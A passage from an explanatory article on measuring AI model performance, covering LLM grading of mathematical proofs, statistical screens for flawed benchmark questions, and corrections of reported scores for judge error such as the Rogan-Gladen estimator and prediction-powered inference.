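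Requiring valid reasoning as well as a correct answer lowers some models' scores more than others', so it can change their ranking. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had experts check the reasoning behind correct answers to recent competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The drop was far larger on a set of inequality problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), where Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% to 6.0% when every step had to be valid. Those are 2025 models, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap is smaller for the best and largest models.

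### Grading proofs without an answer key

A problem that asks for a proof often has no final answer to compare, so the grader must judge the argument itself. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training grade 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Eleven language models, six of which appear here, then judged the same proofs.

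| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 0.34 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8% | 61.3% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 0.32 |

Graders would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because the researchers removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 matched the expert verdict 89.3% of the time on 292 competition proofs.

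Kong and colleagues sort the rejections of valid proofs into two main types. One is over-strict penalisation, which means rejecting a proof because it omits a routine step, uses an equivalent convention for boundaries or has a harmless flaw in presentation. For example, one grader rejected a valid stability argument because it used a standard linear approximation without repeating the derivation. Over-strict penalisation accounted for 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrongful rejections.

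In an interpretation mismatch, the grader rejects a definition that is equivalent to its own. For example, a grader rejected a proof that defined the Borel sets, a standard collection of sets of real numbers, using closed intervals, which include their endpoints, instead of open intervals, which exclude them. Both definitions give the same collection, because the closed interval [a, b] is the intersection of all the open intervals (a − 1/n, b + 1/n), and the open interval (a, b) is the union of the closed intervals [a + 1/n, b − 1/n]. Mismatches made up 5 of the 17 wrongful rejections by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, and none of GPT-5.5's.

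When graders accepted flawed proofs, the error they missed was most often an unjustified leap, as in 51 of GPT-5.5's 112 wrongful acceptances. One flawed proof in the benchmark reaches the true conclusion that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It correctly shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same form of argument would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. If N is the largest, N² can't exceed N, so N must be 1.

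The experts' strict standard affects these rates. They counted a proof as correct only if it had neither a fatal error nor a "recoverable" one, such as a slip in notation. Eleven of GPT-5.5's 112 wrongful acceptances were proofs that cited the wrong earlier step or lemma for an otherwise correct statement. A journal referee might well accept such a proof and ask for a correction.

A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1% when full credit required finding the errors the experts had found.

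Other studies show that the direction of the errors depends on the setup. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), one prompt made graders more likely to reject correct proofs. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gave near-zero marks to some correct proofs because the model that wrote them had first tried and abandoned a wrong approach. Human markers ignored the abandoned attempts. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which judges gave generous partial credit even after noticing a fatal error.

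Requiring several verdicts to agree makes a grader stricter. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader and accepted a proof only if the grader accepted it in all eight passes. On 94 held-out proofs, this cut acceptance of flawed proofs from 23.0% to 15.0%, while acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the passes had erred independently, acceptance of valid proofs would have fallen to about 19%. The passes evidently repeat most of one another's mistakes, so adding more would probably help little. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found a similar trade-off when combining three different judges. A unanimous rule gave the highest precision (0.855), and a majority vote gave the highest recall (0.912).

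Expert marks contain errors as well. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4%. If each errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p of about 5%. The true rate could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle gap will agree. Judges find it even harder to agree when they give partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time. Overall, they still agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models agreed with them.

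### Checking 21 proofs step by step

Sun tried to reduce wrongful acceptances by making a model write out the details of each step. The model splits a proof into single deductions and lists what each one takes from earlier in the proof, which outside theorems it uses, and what is routine algebra or logic. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source. The model can call a step flawed only if it names a specific false statement or invalid inference, and a second check must confirm the flaw. The method accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it if a flaw is confirmed or if five further attempts bring no progress.

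The test set had 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs from FirstProof, a challenge with research-level problems. The results are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Step by step, with sources | 8 | 10 |

The step-by-step method rejected three valid proofs, all of which relied on unstated conventions. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows these entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive for matrices of this kind.

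Catching ten out of ten invalid proofs is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 69% to 100%, so the method could still accept almost a third of invalid proofs. The method accepted 8 out of 11 valid proofs, which gives an interval from 39% to 94%. Repeating the trials on the same proofs doesn't narrow either interval. The method would have to catch 72 out of 72 invalid proofs to bring the upper limit on the false positive rate down to 5%.

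When Sun ran the method ten more times on a shortened version of one flawed proof, it accepted the proof once. It's also unclear whether the method outperforms simpler ones. Reading one sentence at a time gave the same total of 18 correct verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked only to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included FirstProof material.

### Is grading only the answer good enough?

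Grading final answers takes much less work than grading reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 expert judges and four weeks to mark about 5,000 proofs, while a program can check that many short answers almost instantly. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same verdicts, and well-chosen problems make lucky guesses rare. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right.

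*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) combines proof grading with final-answer grading. Mathematicians wrote 77 research-level proof problems and added follow-up questions with short answers to many of them. One problem asks for a formula for the number of certain graphs, and its follow-ups ask for the values at 3, 8 and 10,000. Listing cases is not feasible for 10,000. On the 45 problems with both kinds of marks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.51, and GPT-5.4 came first on both. Schmitt and colleagues call final answers a "useful proxy" for ability.

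A correlation of 0.51 means one score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the short answers and wrote complete proofs for 49% of the problems, though these figures cover different sets of questions.

A model may also get an answer without deriving it by recalling it from memory, which a large answer space doesn't prevent. Mang and colleagues made their small model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for at least 33% of the problems on each benchmark, and for 83% of the problems where it had produced a miracle step. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised answers, though they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

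Answer-only scores therefore can't support a claim that a model reasons soundly. But adding an imperfect judge of reasoning doesn't always measure sound reasoning more accurately. At the error rates Gemini 2.5 Pro had in the miracle-steps study, the judge makes fewer errors than answer matching only if more than about 15% of the right answers rest on unsound reasoning. On OlympiadBench, where the share was 53%, accepting every right answer produced 124 errors and the judge made 24. On MATH-500, where it was 14%, accepting every right answer produced 44 errors and the judge made 50, all by rejecting sound solutions.

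## Using patterns of model responses to find flawed questions

Experts found most of the faults described so far by reading questions, patches or proofs one at a time. That takes too long for a benchmark like MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) propose looking at which models passed which questions, picking out the questions with unusual patterns, and having experts read only those.

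They look for three kinds of flaw:

- An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings, but the key allows only one. In a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Ezra has read 300 books in an hour, twice as many as Ahmed, and decides to read 150 more. The key gives their combined total as 675, which assumes that Ahmed reads more too. If only Ezra does, the total is 600.
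- A wrong key gives the wrong answer to a clear question. In another GSM8K problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300. The key says $2,280, but the sum is $2,180.
- Faulty grading rejects correct answers even though the key is right. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study gives the example of a model that answers "$4.00" when the grader accepts only "4".

Flawed questions can determine how models rank once the models have nearly solved a benchmark. On GSM8K, an earlier revision of the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

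### Why strong models should do better on every question

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of reporting a single average score. Suppose that a model's total score captures everything its results reveal about its ability, and that results on different questions are independent once ability is known. Then all the questions measure one ability, θ, and the probability of passing question j is

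P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − z_j)))

where z_j is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which comes from research on human testing. The probability rises with ability on every question, however hard or easy, so results on any two questions should be positively related. If strong models fail a question and weak models pass it, something other than the shared ability is probably affecting the verdicts.

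One such question, in the AI safety test AIR-Bench, asks in mock Australian slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" means "woman" here, so the request invites a stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored higher than models that understood it.

The study measures the relationship in three ways:

- Item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between the results on one question (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and the models' total scores.
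- Tetrachoric correlation compares two questions. It assumes that each pass or fail reflects a hidden, normally distributed score that is above or below a pass mark. It is the correlation between the two hidden scores that would produce the observed numbers of models passing both questions, only one, or neither. Each question gets the average of its correlations with all the others.
- Item scalability adds up a question's covariances with all the others and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.

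With M models, and with both sums running over every other question k, item scalability is

Z_j = √(M − 1) · Σ Cov(X_j, X_k) / √(Σ Var(X_j)·Var(X_k))

where X_j is the result on question j. Under the Rasch model, none of the three should be negative, apart from sampling noise.

Here is a made-up example with six models and four questions:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
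|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | −0.73 | |

For a question with only passes and fails, the item-total correlation is

r = (T₁ − T₀)·√(p(1 − p))/s

where T₁ and T₀ are the average totals of the models that passed and failed, p is the share that passed, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. On question 4, the three models that passed have an average total of 1.67 and the three that failed have 2.67. The standard deviation is 0.687, so r = −1 × 0.5/0.687, or −0.73. The question's scalability is also negative, at −2.86.

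Suppose an expert finds that the key for question 4 is wrong, and that models A, B and C gave the right answer while the others gave the answer in the key. The corrected totals are 4, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0. Model C, which had tied with D and E, is now two points ahead of them.

A question counts towards its own total, which raises its item-total correlation. Leaving each question out of its own total lowers the correlation to −0.90 for question 4 and to zero for question 2. Nothing is wrong with question 2, but its correlation falls to zero because question 4, its exact opposite, makes up a third of the remaining total. With a thousand questions, a single bad one has almost no effect on the correlations of the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses this corrected correlation on MMLU and reports 0.84 for one question and values near or below zero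 for two others.

### What experts found in nine benchmarks

The models' results came from HELM, a public leaderboard that stores results for individual questions.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Who reviewed the flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | A psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
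| AIR-Bench | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's authors |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | A native Thai speaker |
| MedQA | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two professionals |
| OpenbookQA | 91 | 500 | Reviewers using public sources such as Wikipedia |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Reviewers using public sources such as Wikipedia |

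Truong and colleagues first tested the statistics on GSM8K, where an earlier review had marked 88 of the 997 questions as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer key. All three statistics found these questions sooner than two simpler measures of disagreement between models did. But each statistic soon stopped finding many more, and the three missed different questions.

The researchers therefore tried combining the statistics. One method converted each statistic to a rank, put the ranks on a common scale and averaged them. The others used votes, with each statistic flagging roughly the most suspicious 31% of questions. Requiring all three votes gave a high yield at first but found fewer flaws in total. Accepting any single vote found more flaws but also sent reviewers more questions that had none, and a majority vote fell in between.

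For the expert review, the researchers used only tetrachoric correlation. Experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of the nine benchmarks, 450 in all. Precision, the share of these questions that really were flawed, was at most 84% (42 of 50). *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks rather than the highest of the nine. The results are also hard to compare, because 50 questions are a fifth of the clinical knowledge set but less than 1% of AIR-Bench.

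Some of the flaws were obvious. An econometrics answer key defined a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables". In ThaiExam, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. The GSM8K reviewer found 16 flawed questions that the earlier review had missed, so some apparent false alarms in the first test were probably real flaws.

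### What the LLM reviewer added

Faulty grading takes the most work to find, because someone has to read the models' responses as well as the question and key. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review each question first. o1 received the question, the key and several graded responses, and labeled the question valid or invalid. If it chose "invalid", it also named one of the three kinds of flaw and gave a short reason for a person to check.

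This method was tested on the first 100 questions of GSM8K. People judged about 30 to be flawed: 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key.

The study reports o1's precision as 98%, but that can't be right if only about 30 questions were flawed, because a precision that rounds to 98% requires at least 39 correct flags. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct, which would still be a good result.

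These 100 questions were chosen without using the statistics, so they also indicate how often a reviewer would find flaws without a screen. If 30% of all GSM8K questions are flawed, picking questions at random would have a precision of 30%. There would be about 300 flawed questions, and a list of 50 could contain at most a sixth of them. For the other eight benchmarks, the rate of flaws among unflagged questions is unknown, so it's unclear how much better the screen was than picking questions at random.

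### The screen's own errors

Screening questions by the pattern of model responses is a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the question is sound. A type I error is flagging a sound question, and a type II error is missing a flawed one.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give enough data to estimate both. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, most of which ask which of several responses is better. For each question, they fitted curves relating a model's ability to its chance of matching the key. They flagged the question if the results fitted better when the chance fell towards zero for very able models than when it rose towards one. This flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions they could analyse. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. Those percentages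 imply roughly these counts:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 708 | 166 | 874 |
| Not flagged | 549 | 17,741 | 18,290 |
| Total | 1,257 | 17,907 | 19,164 |

The screen wrongly flagged under 1% of sound questions but missed about 44% of flawed ones, which precision alone would not show. GPT-5.4 judged each answer key using other models' arguments for and against it, so mistakes that strong models share could affect both the screen and its evaluation.

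False alarms are likely when a benchmark measures more than one skill. Suppose a mathematics test includes a few questions in Thai, and the models best at Thai are weak at mathematics. The models strongest at mathematics will fail these questions and weaker ones will pass, so the screen will flag the questions even if their answer keys are correct. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, recommend screening each topic separately in such cases.

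A question can also mislead only the stronger models. Land and Bikel flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. Weak models guessed almost at random on these six, while strong models agreed on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. Land and Bikel treated all the GPQA keys as correct because the keys were too hard to check, so some of the six questions may have wrong keys.

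Whether a flag is a false alarm can depend on what the benchmark is meant to test. One ThaiExam question asks what a doctor should do when the national anthem starts while they are running to an emergency. The keyed answer is to keep running, but by a route where nobody can see. The Stanford study calls the question ambiguous because running straight there is at least as defensible, but the question might be sound as a test of Thai social expectations.

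The screen misses flaws that affect all models alike. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. Land and Bikel had 27 such questions and inspected them by hand. When FrontierMath launched, models failed almost all of its questions. Epoch AI later found errors in it through an AI-assisted review of the problems themselves.

Some flaws make a question look better. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, found that questions with writing flaws or shortcuts separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than other questions. A question with a wrong answer key would also look sound if strong models had learned that key. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to score other models' responses agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for similar models. If most strong models had learned the same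 keys, the screen would not have flagged them.

The method also works only if most questions are sound, because it measures each model's strength by its performance on the rest of the benchmark. In an earlier draft of their paper, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models answering 200 questions, about half of which favoured weaker models. Tetrachoric correlation and scalability did no better than chance at finding the flawed questions, probably because the total score no longer tracked ability.

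Using more models makes the screen more reliable if the models differ enough. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In Land and Bikel's data, precision among the 100 most suspicious questions was 98% with 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

The choice of statistic mattered on one benchmark but not on another. Hardy and colleagues, two of whom worked on the Stanford study, calculated how often each statistic ranks a flawed question as more suspicious than a sound one. On GSM8K, the figure was 87% for tetrachoric correlation, scalability, correlation with the total score, and their own new statistic. On high-school mathematics, it was 91% for the new statistic and 77–79% for the other three. These figures may be too high, because the list of flawed questions came partly from reviews guided by such statistics, and any flawed question those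 reviews missed was counted as sound.

### Does cleaning favour the strongest models?

Deleting questions that strong models fail and weak models pass will widen the gap between them, whether or not the questions are flawed. Suppose a strong model passes 800 of 1,000 questions and a weak one passes 600. A screen for this pattern flags 40 questions that are not flawed. The strong model passes 4 of them and the weak model passes 24. If the benchmark's owners delete all 40, the strong model scores 82.9% and the weak one 60.0%, so the lead grows from 20 to 22.9 percentage points.

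Deleting questions can also hide future progress. If today's best models share a misconception, a better model would stand out on the questions that expose it. Removing those questions makes the current models look closer to perfect and hides the better model's advantage.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows that a question filter built using one model can fail for another. The study removed questions from a law exam that one model could answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining 67.8% of questions, that model scored 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5%. The same problem arises whenever a few models' results decide which questions stay, including when questions are removed because models failed them.

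*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked for such bias by comparing 15 models from the five families used in its filtering with three models from other families. It attributed the large difference to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group, arguing that a systematic bias would have raised all five families above the other three models. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a filter could favour some families more than others.

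Expert review removes much of the danger of discarding sound questions that strong models fail, because an expert can work out the answer and keep the question. Land and Bikel accordingly describe their flags as "a review queue and not a relabeling". Correcting a faulty key, where possible, is better than deleting the question, because strong models that don't match the corrected key then lose credit. The expert's judgement has to be independent, though, and an LLM reviewer may share the misconception that caused the flag.

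Correcting only the flagged questions biases scores somewhat in favour of strong models, even if every correction is right. The screen mostly finds flaws that lower these models' scores and overlooks flaws that raise them, such as a wrong reference answer that the models have learned. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro had a similar gap, since nobody examined the tasks that its filter had not flagged.

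Auditing a random sample of unflagged questions shows roughly how much the screen has missed. Ideally, reviewers get flagged and unflagged questions in one shuffled list, so the flags can't influence them. Suppose a screen flags 50 of 1,000 questions and experts confirm that 42 are flawed. They also read a random 100 of the other 950 and find five flawed. That suggests about 48 flawed questions among the 950, so the screen found slightly under half of the total. The 95% interval is wide, from about 16 to 107. Regrading the models on the sampled questions would also roughly indicate whether the missed flaws help or hurt strong models. Even if the experts found no flaws in the sample, up to about 3% of the unflagged questions, or 28, could still be flawed.

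## Correcting a reported score for known grader errors

Evaluators can use screening and expert review to find individual questions with wrong verdicts. If they know the grader's error rates, they can also correct the total score without changing individual verdicts. In November 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed doing this for LLM judges and gave a confidence interval for the corrected score.

### From recorded accuracy to true accuracy

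Recorded accuracy is p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, as the first section showed. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

If the lenient judge from that section, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, marks 720 of 1,000 outputs correct, the formula gives 0.42/0.60, or 70%. With 700 correct outputs, the judge would accept 630 of them and 90 of the 300 incorrect ones, which adds up to the 720 reported.

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have a disease. If 1% of a population is ill, and a test detects 90% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy, 5.85% of people will test positive. The formula converts that 5.85% back to 1%.

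The denominator is Youden's J, so the formula fails when J is zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out. Dividing by a small positive J magnifies every error in the numerator. The result can also be impossible. If the judge above marked 25% of a model's outputs correct, the formula would give −8%, which Lee and colleagues' code reports as zero.

### The calibration set and one interval in full

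To estimate q1 and q0, evaluators need a calibration set, which is a set of outputs marked by both the judge and human experts. Say the experts find 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, and the judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the incorrect ones. These counts give q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, but another 200 outputs would have given slightly different rates. The variance of the corrected score therefore has three parts:

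Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J²

Here n is the number of outputs being scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the calibration set.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded accuracy | 0.72 × 0.28/1,000 | 0.000202 |
| Specificity | 0.3² × 0.7 × 0.3/100 | 0.000189 |
| Sensitivity | 0.7² × 0.9 × 0.1/100 | 0.000441 |
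| Sum | | 0.000832 |

The square root of the sum is 0.0288. Dividing by J = 0.6 gives a standard error of 0.048, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.094. The 95% interval runs from 60.6% to 79.4%.

Simple intervals like this one can be unreliable for small samples. Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a 2014 refinement that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each calibration rate, so q1 becomes 91/102 and q0 becomes 71/102. It also adds about two of each to the counts behind the recorded score, which becomes 0.719. These values give a corrected score of 0.706 with a standard error of 0.0496. After a final adjustment moves the center by 0.0004, the interval runs from 60.9% to 80.4%.

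About three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even with unlimited judge verdicts, the simple interval would shrink only from ±9.4 to ±8.2 points.

For this model, the uncorrected 72% is the better estimate. Its typical error (bias and chance combined) is about 2.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the corrected score, because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel at a true accuracy of 70%. At a true accuracy of 40%, this judge overstates the score by 14 points, so the correction would be well worth the extra noise. Evaluators need a calibration set to tell which case they are in.

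### How to divide the expert labels

The two calibration terms in the variance needn't be equal, so an even split of the labels usually isn't the best one. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

m0/m1 = ((1 − θ)/θ)·√(q0(1 − q0)/(q1(1 − q1)))

For an accurate judge, this is approximately (1/p − 1)·√κ, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1) is the ratio of the two error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating κ from a pilot set of about ten labeled outputs of each kind, then using the formula to divide the remaining labels.

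In the example, κ is 3 and the rule gives 80 incorrect and 120 correct outputs, which narrows the interval only slightly, from ±9.4 to ±9.3 points. For a model whose true accuracy is 20%, the rule gives 141 incorrect and 59 correct outputs and narrows the interval more, from ±13.2 to ±11.6 points.

Nobody knows which outputs are incorrect until an expert has checked them, so if a model is right 70% of the time, experts would have to mark about 267 outputs to find 80 incorrect ones. They can't save time by checking only the outputs the judge rejected, because the judge would then appear to have rejected every incorrect output.

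### Simulations and human votes

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 test outputs, 200 calibration outputs and 10,000 repetitions. At all but a few levels, the ordinary interval around the recorded score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every level. Results were similar for other error rates and for 500 calibration outputs. The simulated judges erred at fixed rates by design, so these simulations test the mathematics, not whether real judges err at fixed rates.

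A second test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. The goal was to estimate each model's win rate, treating people's votes as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and 10% of them formed the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

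With three other judges, Lee and colleagues also counted how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correction helped the first two judges. GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, and with a small calibration set, the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. Lee and colleagues note that correction helped once the calibration set was larger. But the larger calibration set left fewer pairs for testing, and the corrected judge's 75% is still below the 86% the uncorrected judge achieved on the bigger test set.

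### Getting more from the same labels

Anyone who has paid for 200 expert labels could also ignore the judge and estimate the score from the labels alone. If the experts find 140 of 200 random outputs from the model correct, the estimate is 70% ± 6.4 points, a narrower interval than the corrected judge gives.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming that its verdicts are free and unlimited. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the corrected judge beats the experts alone only when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and many leading models score above that range on older benchmarks. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving one of the models, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

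The Rogan-Gladen estimator does poorly here because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It makes no use of the share of calibration outputs that were correct, 70%, which is direct evidence of the model's accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with methods that use this evidence.

One of these is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the experts' on the calibration set and subtracts the difference from the recorded score. In a random calibration set of 140 correct and 60 incorrect outputs, the example judge accepts 126 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones, for a pass rate of 72%. The experts' pass rate is 70%, so PPI subtracts two points from the recorded 72%.

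A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

θ = y + λ(p − p_c)

Here y is the experts' pass rate on the calibration set and p_c is the judge's. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the experts' labels alone. The best weight is

λ = n/(n + m) · θ(1 − θ)J/(p(1 − p))

where m is the size of the calibration set. In the example, λ is 0.52. It falls to zero as J does, so a useless judge does no harm.

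| Method, with 200 expert labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 1,000 judge verdicts | 70% ± 9.4 |
| Experts alone | 70% ± 6.4 |
| PPI, 1,000 judge verdicts | 70% ± 6.2 |
| PPI++, 1,000 judge verdicts | 70% ± 5.3 |

The experts alone would need about 291 labels to match PPI++, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth about 91 labels.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than PPI for any imperfect judge that beats chance, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ matches maximum likelihood, which chooses the accuracy and error rates that make the data most probable. It also matches an estimator based on the efficient influence function, a statistical tool for finding the smallest achievable variance. In simulations with q1 = q0 = 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from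 PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would have given narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and their verdicts seem to have added nothing useful.

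The efficient methods assume that the calibration set has the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs as the test set, and they can give a wrong score when it doesn't. If the example's calibration set is half correct and half incorrect, the judge passes 60% of it and the experts pass 50%, so PPI subtracts ten points and reports 62% instead of 70%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 70%, because it doesn't use the calibration set's mix.

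### What grader errors do to a comparison

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the measured gap between their accuracies is J times the true gap, so the number of questions needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/J². If the true accuracies are 70% and 75%, a perfect grader needs about 1,250 questions per model, drawn as separate random samples, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The example judge records accuracies of 72% and 75%, so it needs about 3,400 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed with either grader.

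The Rogan-Gladen correction restores the size of the gap between two scores, but it doesn't recover the statistical evidence lost to grader errors. Dividing by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) enlarges the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so the z-score stays the same. Including the uncertainty in J lowers the z-score slightly.

Correction can widen a false gap between two models when the judge's error rates differ between them. PPI needs new expert labels for every model, whereas Rogan-Gladen can reuse one set of error rates if those rates are the same for all models. Reusing them saves money, but the Omni-MATH-2 comparison gave reasons to doubt that the rates are the same. Suppose evaluators calibrate the example judge on model B and reuse the rates for model A. Both models have a true accuracy of 70%, but the judge accepts only 84% of A's correct outputs. The recorded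 scores are 72% for B and 67.8% for A. Correction changes them to 70% and 63%, which widens the false gap from 4.2 points to 7.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general result. Using B's rates for A shifts A's score by

[θ·(q1A − q1B) − (1 − θ)·(q0A − q0B)]/J_B

where θ is A's true accuracy and the last letter of each symbol shows the model. The smaller J is, the larger the shift.

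Fiedler tested this on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The answer key supplied the true verdicts. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

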